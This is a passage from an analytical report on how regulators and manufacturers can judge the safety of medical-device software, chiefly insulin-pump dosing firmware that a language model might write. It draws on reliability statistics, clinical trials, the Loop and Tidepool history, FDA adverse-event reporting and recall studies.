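Even modest statistical claims depend on assumptions about the test, including that its conditions resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test inputs must be statistically representative of those in operation, and that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by an expert committee in the US National Academies, gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software. The software was dependable in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the faster Ariane 5, a number grew too large for the program to store, and the rocket was lost. Participants in a pump trial usually have training and a clinic to call, so their record is weaker evidence about a wearer with an old phone, a crowded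 radio environment and nobody to ask.

The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate stays constant over time. It counts 300 people using a device for six months as equal to one person using it for 150 years, which is wrong for any fault that depends on how long the device has been running. In 2004 an air traffic control centre in California lost voice contact with its aircraft because a software countdown timer reached zero. The National Research Council committee recounts that the authorities knew of the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not followed the order. A pump with a counter that overflows after 200 days would pass a six-month trial and then fail for every long-term user.

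Finally, a failure-free record is evidence only about the version of the program that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse it can make the program. To be confident that the repaired version is even as reliable as the old one, the company would have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The National Research Council committee wrote, "A modified system is a new system." Changing one part can disrupt another that was left unchanged, and with many programming languages simply recompiling the code can do so. The committee cites an FDA study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced during maintenance, after the original development.

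Companies carry evidence over from one version to the next, and repeating a six-month trial after correcting a spelling mistake on a screen would make no sense. But the claim that a change cannot affect dosing rests on knowledge of the code, not on the trial. When a language model rewrites a whole program, the old version's patient-years count towards the new one only as far as someone can show that the two behave alike.

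### Prior knowledge, simulation and modest targets

The rule of three ignores everything the company knew about the pump before the test. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include it. The observer expresses an initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and updates it with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the probability of no failure during a further time t, after a time t₀ without failures, is

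((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the initial belief. An observer who starts in ignorance sets a to 1 and b to 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 150 clean patient-years, there is then an even chance of getting through the next 150 without a failure. A population of 100,000 users would get through them in about 13 hours.

A well-founded initial belief improves the result. With a set to 1, b works like failure-free experience counted before the trial. If the company can justify setting b to 10,000 patient-years, the expected failure rate is 1 in 10,000 patient-years before the trial and 1 in 10,150 after it. The company may be right to be confident, but nearly all of its confidence came from outside the trial.

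Past success with a development method gives only limited confidence in the next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who knows nothing else, and has seen a method succeed n times out of n, should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good pumps in a row, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next pump falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar software projects are. A company that moves from its own programmers to a language model, or from one model to its successor, would have little reason to count its earlier successes as evidence.

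Simulation is more practical for a pump. Butler and Finelli's impossibly long test times are for flight controls that handle ten or more inputs a second, and they acknowledge that a system that is slow in use but can be tested quickly is different. An insulin pump that makes one dosing decision every five minutes would make about 3.2 billion decisions in 30,000 patient-years. If a computer can simulate one decision in a tenth of a second, 100 computers could simulate them all in about five weeks.

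Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts remain, including whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges each result can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Both concerns are serious for a pump. Simulated patients can exercise the dosing formula billions of times, but a fault that appears when a radio message arrives while the pump is saving its records may never occur on a desktop computer, and the double dose will not occur if the simulator never loses a message.

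Another reply is that many devices do not need extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini made this point themselves in 1993, noting that human surgeons make mistakes, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk. Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability a company can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for tests.

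Whether an insulin pump must be ultrareliable depends on the failure rate required of it. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A pump that fails 0.02 times per patient-year, or once in about 440,000 hours, falls far short of that standard, while one that fails once in 10,000 patient-years, or about 88 million hours, easily meets it. US law sets neither rate. Regulators instead judge whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, and people who calculate their own insulin doses also make dangerous mistakes. A trial can therefore support approval by showing that wearers do better overall, even if it could not detect the rarest software errors.

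Better treatment can justify the added risk of a new kind of pump, but a firmware rewrite that leaves the features unchanged gives the wearer no benefit to weigh against the new risk. The reasonable standard for such a rewrite is that the new program should be no more dangerous than the old one. If the old program has a long record with few failures, it will be hard to show by testing that the new one fails as rarely.

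### The dependability case

The National Research Council's committee started from the same statistical limits and asked what developers should provide instead. It concluded that the method used to build software is not evidence that the software is dependable, because the link between good process and good product is too weak. In manufacturing, inspectors can sample a batch and draw conclusions about the rest because a stable process turns out nearly identical items, but software teams rarely build the same thing twice. The committee said that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

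The National Research Council committee judged that testing alone will rarely establish high levels of dependability, although no system is dependable without extensive testing. Physical materials usually behave smoothly, so a beam that holds one tonne and two tonnes will hold one and a half. Software has no such continuity, so a correct answer for one input does not guarantee one for the next.

The committee wanted developers to supply a dependability case, which is an explicit claim about what the system will do, backed by evidence and argument that outsiders can check. The FDA later asked makers of infusion pumps for something similar. A case for an insulin pump might claim that the pump will never deliver more than a stated amount of insulin in an hour, whatever command the phone or dosing program sends.

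- The software's specification, together with facts about the world, must guarantee the claim. Those facts might include how much insulin one turn of the motor delivers and which strength of insulin the wearer loads.
- Only a small part of the program can affect the limit, for example because the limiter runs on its own processor and shares no memory with the rest.
- That small part works, as tests, analysis of the code or a mathematical proof can show.

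The second part is the hardest for ordinary firmware. In C, a careless instruction in one module can overwrite another module's memory. Unless the developers restrict the language and check that the code complies, or separate the modules in hardware, the argument has to cover every line of the program, including the code that draws the menus. The committee therefore recommended making the critical part small and simple, and planning the case from the start, since adding it later is usually too expensive. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build.

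Under this approach, firmware is judged the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and a company could not defend it just by pointing to its certified quality system. The committee did tell developers to be especially wary of code generation tools "whose behavior is poorly understood", a description that fits language models. It also suggested that a complicated checking tool should ideally produce a proof that a simpler tool can verify. By the same reasoning, a company could use a model that nobody fully understands if something simpler can check its output.

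Dependability cases also have weaknesses. A proof covers a formal description of the system, and that description can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such figures, a regulator cannot quantify the strength of a dependability case, just as it cannot for a development process. But the regulator can at least see which claim the company is making and challenge the weakest step in the argument.

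### Wrong requirements and faulty code

A dependability case starts with requirements because the committee believed that most failures start there too. It reported that bugs, meaning code that does not meet its specification, account for only a tiny share of failures, and for 3% in one study of fatal accidents. Far more failures came from mistakes in working out what the software should do, and poor design for human users was the other large source. In 1993 an Airbus landing in Warsaw in strong wind slid along a wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on, and it ran off the end. The code met its specification, which was to block reverse thrust until the aircraft's weight pressed down both main landing gears. The requirement was to block reverse thrust in the air, and whoever wrote the specification had assumed that a plane on the ground would always press down both gears.

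If this holds for medical devices, a reviewer who only compares the code with its specification will miss most dangerous faults. Checking the pump's code against a specification that never mentions repeated orders would not reveal the double-dose fault. The reviewer would do better to start with the requirements and ask someone who wears a pump what happens when the phone loses its connection.

Security is the exception, because the committee found that the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities lie in the code itself. It compared Windows 2000 with Windows Server 2003. Windows 2000 went through a security certification that concentrated on documents and security features, took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely attacks and ran automated tools over the source code during development. Even before it was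 certified, the newer version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities. The data came from Microsoft, which had a member on the committee, and the two products differed in other ways. Still, the comparison is good evidence that examining code finds security flaws that examining documents misses. This matters for a pump that receives commands by radio, because it has to resist attackers.

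The 3% figure is limited evidence because it comes from one study, and the committee itself complained that reliable data on software failures hardly exist. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) studied recalls in which nobody had died or been injured, and drew lessons about better testing as well as more precise requirements. The low share of coding errors in accidents also reflects companies' efforts to catch them. If a company let a model write much more code but kept the same number of reviewers, coding errors could become a larger share of the failures that reach patients.

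### Uses for process evidence

The committee still gave process an important role, though it did not accept it as proof. The evidence in a dependability case concerns a particular version of the program, so the case is worthless if the factory installs a different version from the one engineers analysed. A company therefore needs disciplined records of the components in each build and the tests run on it, to show that the installed program is the one it examined. This matters even more when a coding assistant can change hundreds of files in an afternoon.

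Aviation offers a stronger case for relying on process. Avionics software has an excellent safety record, and many people in the industry credit DO-178B, the standard that prescribed how to develop it. The committee was not convinced that the prescribed steps were the reason. At its top level, the standard also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. A published comparison of systems at the top two levels found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, many of which were serious. In a separate survey, 59% of respondents said that this testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did.

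The committee suggested that the standard may work indirectly, by encouraging a safety culture. Engineers who know that hundreds of lives depend on their code attend closely to detail, distrust their own intuition and welcome criticism. Demanding rules may also drive out careless firms. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because aviation also has thorough accident investigations, strict liability and powerful customers, any of which could account for its safety record.

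If the committee is right about culture, a regulator can learn something about a company from good development records, even when they prove little about the program. The records are weaker evidence of this than they were in 2007, because a language model can now draft them. Better signs would be how often the engineers reject the model's code and whether they can explain the parts they accepted.

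## Clinical trials and performance studies

A company can find out whether a device helps patients without anyone examining the program's code. Most claims about devices rest on four kinds of study. In a bench test, engineers run the device or its software in a laboratory. In an accuracy study on stored data, they run the program on old records and compare its answers with the correct ones. In a prospective study, investigators recruit people first and follow them while they use the device. In a randomised trial, investigators assign participants at random to the device or the alternative.

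### Bench tests and stored data

Tidepool, an American non-profit, makes Tidepool Loop, a phone app that doses insulin through a separate pump. The app's 510(k) summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, describes extensive bench tests. Engineers wrote software that simulated a pump and a glucose sensor. Testers could make the simulated pump start or stop delivery, run low on insulin or battery, or report an error. More than 2,900 automated tests, including checks on the safeguards against known hazards, ran every time the company built the program.

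Tests like these are good at catching a wrong dosing rule. If a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, the calculated dose will differ from the specified one and the test will fail. Engineers can also create conditions that a wearer might meet once in several years. The special controls for dosing programs require makers to show that therapy stays safe when a connection drops and comes back. A tester who thought of losing the confirmation message could find the hypothetical double-dose fault in an afternoon, but the tests cover only the sequences that someone thinks to try.

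Stored data work well for testing a device that reads an input and gives an answer. The maker of a program that looks for strokes can run it on a thousand old scans for which doctors have settled the diagnosis, then calculate its sensitivity (the share of real strokes it flags) and specificity (the share of scans without a stroke that it leaves unflagged). Such a study would expose a badly trained model, or ordinary code that flips an image before the model reads it, but it would miss most other faults in the surrounding code. For example, the program might attach a result to the wrong patient when two scans arrive together in a busy hospital, but the study probably processes files one at a time.

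For an insulin pump, stored data are much less useful because the recorded glucose readings depend partly on the doses the wearer received. If the new program would have given more insulin at noon, the reading at one o'clock would have differed by an unknown amount. Companies therefore use simulated patients, which are sets of equations that predict how glucose responds to food and insulin. Testing on simulated patients can reveal that a new rule gives too much insulin after large meals, but it cannot reveal a radio fault that the simulation leaves out.

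### What a study in patients can detect

A prospective study tests the device with real phones, meals and mistakes, so it can reveal common problems that nobody specified, such as a connection that often fails at night. Without a comparison group, though, investigators cannot easily separate the device's effect from other changes. People often try a new treatment after a bad few months, and many would have improved anyway. Randomisation deals with this because the groups differ at the start only by chance.

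The usual measure for insulin systems is time in range, the percentage of the day that a person's glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. If it varies between people with a standard deviation s, and each group has n people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

With s at 14 percentage points and 50 people in each group, the margin is about 5.5 points. A trial of that size would easily detect a dosing rule that lowered wearers' results by 15 points, but an error that lowered them by 2 points, or about half an hour a day, would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 380 people in each group.

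Rare faults hardly change an average. Suppose one of the 50 people on the new system receives a double dose and spends three hours with low glucose during a two-week measuring period. The group's average falls by less than 0.02 points. Investigators would have to find the event in a safety report, and someone would have to suspect the software.

### How much evidence exists for AI-enabled devices

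The best counts of these studies concern AI-enabled devices, because the FDA publishes a list of them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not specify for 180 (20%).

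Of the 505 reported studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 53 of the 903 devices (6%) had a study that the documents identified as prospective or randomised. The real share could be much higher, since many of the 259 may also have been prospective or randomised, and a public summary can leave out work that the FDA's reviewers saw. Devices that were later recalled were less likely to have a reported study.

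*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in an earlier version of the list, which had 691 devices. The summaries gave no study design for 323 of them. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300.

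Lunde's 2026 article in *PLOS Digital Health* also arrives at three devices, out of 1,357 authorised by December 2025, but by a different method. The team searched PubMed automatically for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". It then pulled trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked them by hand, and looked for publications from those trials. This led to 34 devices with a registered trial. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the trials, and a process measure, such as speed of work, in three. The other three had a main endpoint that the team counted as patient-centred, meaning death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life.

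The article is presented as an evidence census, which counts studies without pooling their results. Part of it is advocacy for putting AI devices through staged trials, ending in one of at least 2,000 people. The authors acknowledge that they may have missed companies' private studies, that some FDA summaries were not fully readable, and that they did not look systematically for unregistered studies. The title's phrase "3 actually tested on patient outcomes" is therefore stronger than the method allows. The search found no registered trial with a patient-outcome endpoint for the other 1,354, but this does not show that nobody tested them.

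The definition of a patient-centred outcome is also strict. Physiological measurements do not count unless the trial links them to clinical events, so a randomised trial of an insulin system with time in range as its main endpoint would probably fall among the 28. That seems too strict for insulin, because glucose is what the device controls and low glucose is itself dangerous. Not every AI tool would need an outcome trial, either. One would make little sense for a program that measures heart volume on a scan if an accuracy study had already shown that its measurements match those of experts.

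Larger trials would establish whether patients benefit from more of these devices, but would be less useful for detecting rare programming errors. By the rule of three, if no fault appears in a trial of 2,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 participants, at 95% confidence.

### Other software-driven devices

These figures don't show how well companies test ordinary software-driven devices. Lunde lists the lack of a non-AI comparison group as a limitation, and a similar census of pumps, monitors and other devices with conventional software is hard to find. Insulin dosing programs can be compared on a small scale, because the special controls require clinical data and the public summaries describe what each company supplied. The last column of the table shows the rule of three applied to participants' approximate time on the system.

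| Dosing program | Main clinical evidence | Person-years on the system | Upper bound for an event that never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ (Tandem) | Two randomised trials, with 112 people on the system for six months and 78 children for four | 82 | 3.7 per 100 person-years |
| SmartAdjust (Insulet) | 240 people for 13 weeks, no separate control group | 60 | 5 per 100 person-years |
| Omnipod 5 algorithm, 2025 revision (Insulet) | Simulated patients | None | None |
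| Omnipod 6 (Insulet) | 132 people, four weeks on each of two systems | 10 | 30 per 100 person-years |

Three of the four programs were tested in a prospective study in people. Public documents identify such a study for only 6% of the AI-enabled devices that Windecker and colleagues counted. The fourth program, a revision of an earlier one, was tested only on simulated patients. Even the largest figure, 82 person-years, would be too small to rule out thousands of serious events a year among 100,000 users. Later trials in special groups are no bigger. A 2026 review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, includes a trial in which 68 children under six used Control-IQ for 13 weeks and 34 continued with standard care. The system increased time in range by about 12 percentage points, and the investigators could show this large benefit with only 17 person-years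 of use.

### Insulin software written by volunteers

From about 2015, volunteers wrote their own programs to dose insulin for diabetes, published the code and used it on themselves and their children, because commercial systems were slow to arrive. They worked outside any manufacturer's quality system, so their programs offer something close to a natural experiment on whether firmware can be judged by outcomes alone.

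The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 44 people to a volunteer-written system and 53 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor, without automatic insulin adjustment. About half the participants were children aged 7 to 15, and adults up to 70 were eligible. The system combined a modified version of AndroidAPS, an Android phone app, with a dosing algorithm from the related OpenAPS project and a pump that was not yet in production. Participants and investigators knew who had which treatment. The main outcome was time in range during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

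Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the group using the open-source system, whose dosing rule was written by volunteers, and fell from 58% to 55% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three extra hours in range a day. This is about as large as the gain from Control-IQ in the young children, although the two trials studied different people.

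No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which is low blood sugar that requires help from another person. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Forty-four people over 24 weeks make about 20 person-years, so the 95% upper bound is about 15 severe lows per 100 person-years. Because the control group had none either, the trial cannot show which system was safer. At four mealtime doses a day, the participants took roughly 30,000 doses, so even a fault that doubled one dose in 10,000 would have occurred only about three times. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of a common software problem, trouble with the connection.

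In a smaller trial, 20 participants used AndroidAPS for four weeks. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, note that the results were similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns, and argue that such studies should help doctors get over their hesitation. De Bock was also an investigator on CREATE. The argument is fair on glucose control, but 20 people using the system for four weeks add only about one and a half person-years of use in which rare faults could appear.

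Another volunteer program, Loop, runs on an iPhone and is the program from which Tidepool's app was developed. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users aged 1 to 71 for six months. Participants set the system up at home, on their own or with the community's instructions, and their phones uploaded the data. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The rate of severe lows was 18.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before they started using Loop.

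The tenfold fall in severe lows almost certainly overstates the improvement. Participants reported the earlier figure from memory, while investigators reviewed every event reported during the study and counted only those that met a definition. People may also have started using Loop after a period with more severe lows than usual. Tidepool's own summary gives a more cautious comparison, in which 5% of Loop users had a severe low in their first three months, against 6% over three months in a registry of ordinary clinic patients.

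The participants were not typical either. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over recent months, was already good, at 6.8%, and 70% of those who reported their income lived in households earning at least $100,000. The analysis left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled as new users, nearly all because they supplied too little data. Some of them may have lost interest, but others may have given up because the system caused them trouble.

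Lum and colleagues also report that participants used several variants of Loop, so the person-years combine data from different versions of the software. Loop originally worked with older Medtronic pumps because those pumps accepted unsecured remote commands, and 56 of the 558 participants used a Medtronic pump for at least part of the study. Anyone with the right radio could in principle have sent commands to such a pump. No such attack occurred during the study, so the outcomes did not reflect this risk.

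### What Tidepool added before clearance

Tidepool copied Loop's code in 2018 and set out to get it through FDA review. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, it hired some of the people who had worked on the original, and two diabetes charities put $6 million into the effort. Its chief executive, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that the company brought the code "into our existing regulatory quality management system". Tapani Otala, Tidepool's vice-president of engineering, explained in a talk, *From Pull Request to Patient Safety*, that the volunteer project had no formal requirements, so there was nothing to trace the code or the tests back to. This made the job bigger than it sounds.

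Tidepool also changed the program. *Tidepool Loop v1.0* (DiSimone, 2019) sets out the plan that Tidepool gave the FDA before a meeting in June 2019. The plan added limits and warnings for settings such as the maximum dose, and removed a model of insulin action that let people enter an unrealistic duration of as little as two hours. Users would no longer be able to customise the code. The app would also stop reading carbohydrate entries from other apps, because a meal logged in a food diary could lead Loop to deliver insulin that the wearer had not intended. The averages in the clinical study would not have revealed this hazard. Finding it requires knowing how the program gets its data and asking what else might write to the same place.

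Tidepool's published list of filings includes an analysis of the bug reports on the volunteers' public site, a quality assurance strategy, and plans for cybersecurity, wireless tests and usability studies. The final submission contained a hazard analysis under ISO 14971, software tests under IEC 62304, a list of software components, penetration tests and a usability study with 51 people. This is the development file that the FDA expects of any manufacturer. Tidepool applied in December 2020 and received clearance on 23 January 2023, after 767 days, whereas Insulet waited eight weeks for the Omnipod 6.

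Tidepool's clinical evidence came from the Loop study, with existing users added and a longer follow-up, for a total of 872 people and 483 person-years. But the special controls require data that represent the intended users. Only 175 participants were at least six years old, used one of the two permitted insulins and kept their settings within Tidepool's new limits at least 90% of the time. The published event rate implies that they contributed about 54 person-years. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%.

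In the full study, reviewers from the research centre and from Tidepool attributed four of the 95 severe lows to Loop, all in people who had used it before enrolling. Four events in 483 person-years would mean about 830 a year among 100,000 users, although a rate based on four events is very uncertain. The reviewers could also have missed lows that Loop caused, because participants reported events through web surveys and dosing data came from the phone. If a pump delivered a dose that the phone did not record, as in the double-dose fault, the extra insulin could be missing from the data they reviewed.

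### Good outcomes and the missing file

The FDA accepted data from volunteer-written software, used at home without supervision, as clinical evidence for a medical device, but not as a substitute for anything else. Tidepool still had to write the requirements, analyse the hazards and link both to tests, and it must keep doing so. Otala reports that bringing over one later feature from the volunteer version took 12 requirements, 64 risk entries and 69 tests, as well as usability studies and paperwork.

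Tidepool also needed the file for the clinical data to count. The participants had used the volunteers' program with other pumps, through a small radio device that Tidepool's version does not need. In January 2023, Tidepool announced that its app had clearance but was not yet available, because no pump from another company was cleared to work with it. The company had done its tests with a prototype pump and simulators. Applying the data from 483 person-years on the volunteers' program to Tidepool's version depended on the shared algorithm and on documents showing what had changed.

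Deka Research and Development has since obtained clearance for a program called DEKA Loop, with Tidepool Loop as the predicate. According to Innolitics, Deka relied mainly on computer simulation to show clinical equivalence. Each comparison may be sound, but DEKA Loop is two programs removed from the original that people wore in 2019.

None of this proves that the development file made the program safer, because the outcome data come from before Tidepool's changes. A supporter of judging by outcomes could also fairly point out that thousands of people had used the volunteer version, that they did well on average, and that the paperwork delayed a cleared version for years. But average results could not have exposed the food-diary hazard or the unsecured pumps, while people who studied the design could find both.

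The most useful precedent for machine-generated firmware is that the FDA cleared Tidepool's product even though the code was written before the regulatory file. A company could presumably also write the file afterward for code from a language model. But Tidepool started with several years of public bug reports, many users and some of the original programmers on its staff. A program newly written by a model has none of these, so its file would have to rely much more on tests and on people reading the code.

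Even if an event never occurs in 483 person-years, its true rate could still be as high as about six per 1,000 person-years. Under the special controls, if the FDA considers it necessary, the maker of a dosing program must keep collecting data after the device goes on sale to watch for rare adverse events.

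## Adverse-event reports and recalls

Once a pump on sale has 100,000 wearers, it takes less than four months to reach the 30,000 patient-years without a failure that a company would need to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. But nobody follows those wearers as closely as investigators follow trial participants. The FDA learns of failures mainly through recalls and through reports of single events from companies, hospitals and patients.

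### Who must report, and when

US rules require manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" to report adverse events. In *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the FDA counts hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient centres as user facilities, but not doctors' offices. The deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
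|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
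| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

A manufacturer must also send a follow-up report when it learns something it did not know at first, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* also requires user facilities to send the FDA annual reports.

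Anyone may report a problem voluntarily, but a person who wears an insulin pump at home has no duty to do so. In practice the wearer calls the manufacturer's helpline, and the manufacturer decides whether the call describes a reportable event. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) attributes more than 90% of the reports in the FDA's database to manufacturers. The agency therefore depends on manufacturers to recognise failures of their own products and describe them properly.

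### What the FDA's database holds

The reports go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year and has published them in MAUDE since 1999. A typical entry identifies the device, gives the date and type of event, and briefly describes what happened. Some entries also include the manufacturer's analysis. The reporter picks terms from a fixed list to describe the problem.

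These terms mostly describe what somebody noticed, so the number of reports labelled as software problems does not measure the number of software faults. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, 11,850 reports from late April to late August 2026 carried the term "Computer Software Problem" and 52,109 carried "Wireless Communication Problem". The hypothetical double-dose fault could be reported under either term, or under "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", which 72,988 reports carried.

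The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 and said that device reports would move there by the end of May. The new system publishes reports as they arrive. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its note for companies *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), expected users to be able to search device reports back to 1986, compared with the last ten years in MAUDE, and to draw charts from them. Reporting duties did not change, though the agency is dropping some of the codes that companies use in electronic reports. Quicker publication should help people notice clusters of similar events sooner, but unreported events will still be missing.

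### Why reports give no failure rate

In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns that nobody can determine how common an event is, or what caused it, from these reports alone. The expected number of genuine reports in a year is

reports = N × r × q

where N is the number of users, r is the number of failures per user per year, and q is the share of failures that somebody reports. MAUDE supplies only the left-hand side.

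If 100,000 people use a pump that fails once in 10,000 patient-years, there will be about ten failures a year. If people report a tenth of them, the regulator will receive an average of one report a year, and by chance it would receive none in about 37% of years. The regulator would also expect one report a year from a pump with 10,000 users that failed at ten times the rate, or from a pump with 100,000 users that failed at a tenth of the rate if every failure were reported.

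Comparing two versions of a program is no easier. If the company replaces the firmware and the new version fails twice as often, the regulator should expect two reports a year instead of one, but the old version would have produced two or more in about one year in four. A news story about the pump might also raise the share of failures that get reported from a tenth to three tenths, which would triple the count although the device had not changed.

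Many of the reports that do arrive are late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date on which manufacturers said they had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days. Three companies and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Devices with many late reports included infusion pumps and glucose monitors.

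*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release for the study, overstates the number of reports that missed the deadline. Its figure of over 1.2 million includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, which is still a serious failing because 1,004 of them concerned deaths.

Some reports also cover several events at once. For decades the FDA let certain companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and it announced the end of that programme in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the agency had continued the practice through undisclosed exemptions. In 57% of these summary reports, the company reported no identified device or use problem. In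 11%, it wrongly described the report as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

Finding the cause is harder still, because even when a wearer calls, the company may never get the pump back and may have only its own logs to examine. MAUDE therefore includes some events unrelated to the device and lists some real faults as user mistakes.

Every copy of a software version contains the same errors, so one detailed report can be enough to show that every wearer is exposed, provided the company reproduces the failure. MAUDE is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur.

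### What counts as a recall

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, although the agency can order one if a company refuses to deal with a dangerous device. A letter telling wearers to install new firmware can be a recall, even if no product goes back to the factory.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes:

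- Class I: there is a reasonable chance that using the device will cause serious health problems or death.
- Class II: the device might cause temporary or reversible health problems, or there is a remote chance of serious ones.
- Class III: the device breaks the rules but is unlikely to harm anyone.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, in which class III carries the highest risk. They also separate risks only roughly. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) identified 91 computer-related recalls in which the fault could expose people to an immediate physical hazard such as an overdose, an electric shock or a fire, and the FDA had put nearly all of them in class II.

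### Software's share of recalls

The oldest large count comes from Wallace and Kuhn, who found that software caused 165 of the 2,792 quality problems that led to recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991. Later researchers found higher shares, but they identified software recalls in different ways.

| Recalls | Number | Share due to software | How the researchers identified software |
|---|---|---|---|
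| 1983–1991, Wallace and Kuhn | 2,792 | 6% | FDA descriptions of the problem and cause |
| 1992–1998, FDA study | 3,140 | 8% | FDA's own analysis |
| 2006–2011, Alemzadeh and colleagues | 5,294 | 15% | Keyword search, then reading each record |
| 2009–2011, Kramer and colleagues | 1,845 | 15% | Reading the weekly enforcement reports |

The rise is probably due more to the growing amount of software in devices than to any decline in its quality. Nobody counted how many devices contained software in each period, so these figures don't provide a failure rate either.

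Alemzadeh and colleagues started from a wider group of 1,210 recalls that involved a computer, including its battery, sensors and circuits. Software accounted for 778 of them, or 64%, but software recalls covered only 2.3 million of the 12 million devices in the group, compared with 4.2 million for hardware. Manufacturers issued a new software version or a patch in 80% of the software recalls.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) has the longest series, from 1997, when the FDA authorised the first AI-enabled device in the study's list, to March 2024. It counts the recorded root causes of recalls of devices cleared through 510(k). Software design was the cause of 3,103 of the 43,100 recalls in the general group (7%, although the article's text gives 6%), 32% of software-related recalls,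 and 42% of the 162 recalls of devices that use AI or machine learning. Adding other software causes, such as poor control of changes, raises these shares to 9%, 39% and 46%.

The 32% is less informative than it seems. The FDA has no product code for devices that contain software, so Chen and colleagues searched the recall records for the word "software", including in the root-cause field. Their search therefore picked up every recall with the cause "software design", and the percentage depends on how many other recalls mentioned software. The 42% does not have this problem, because the AI group came from the FDA's list of devices. But it is based on only 68 recalls, and companies were still investigating another 37.

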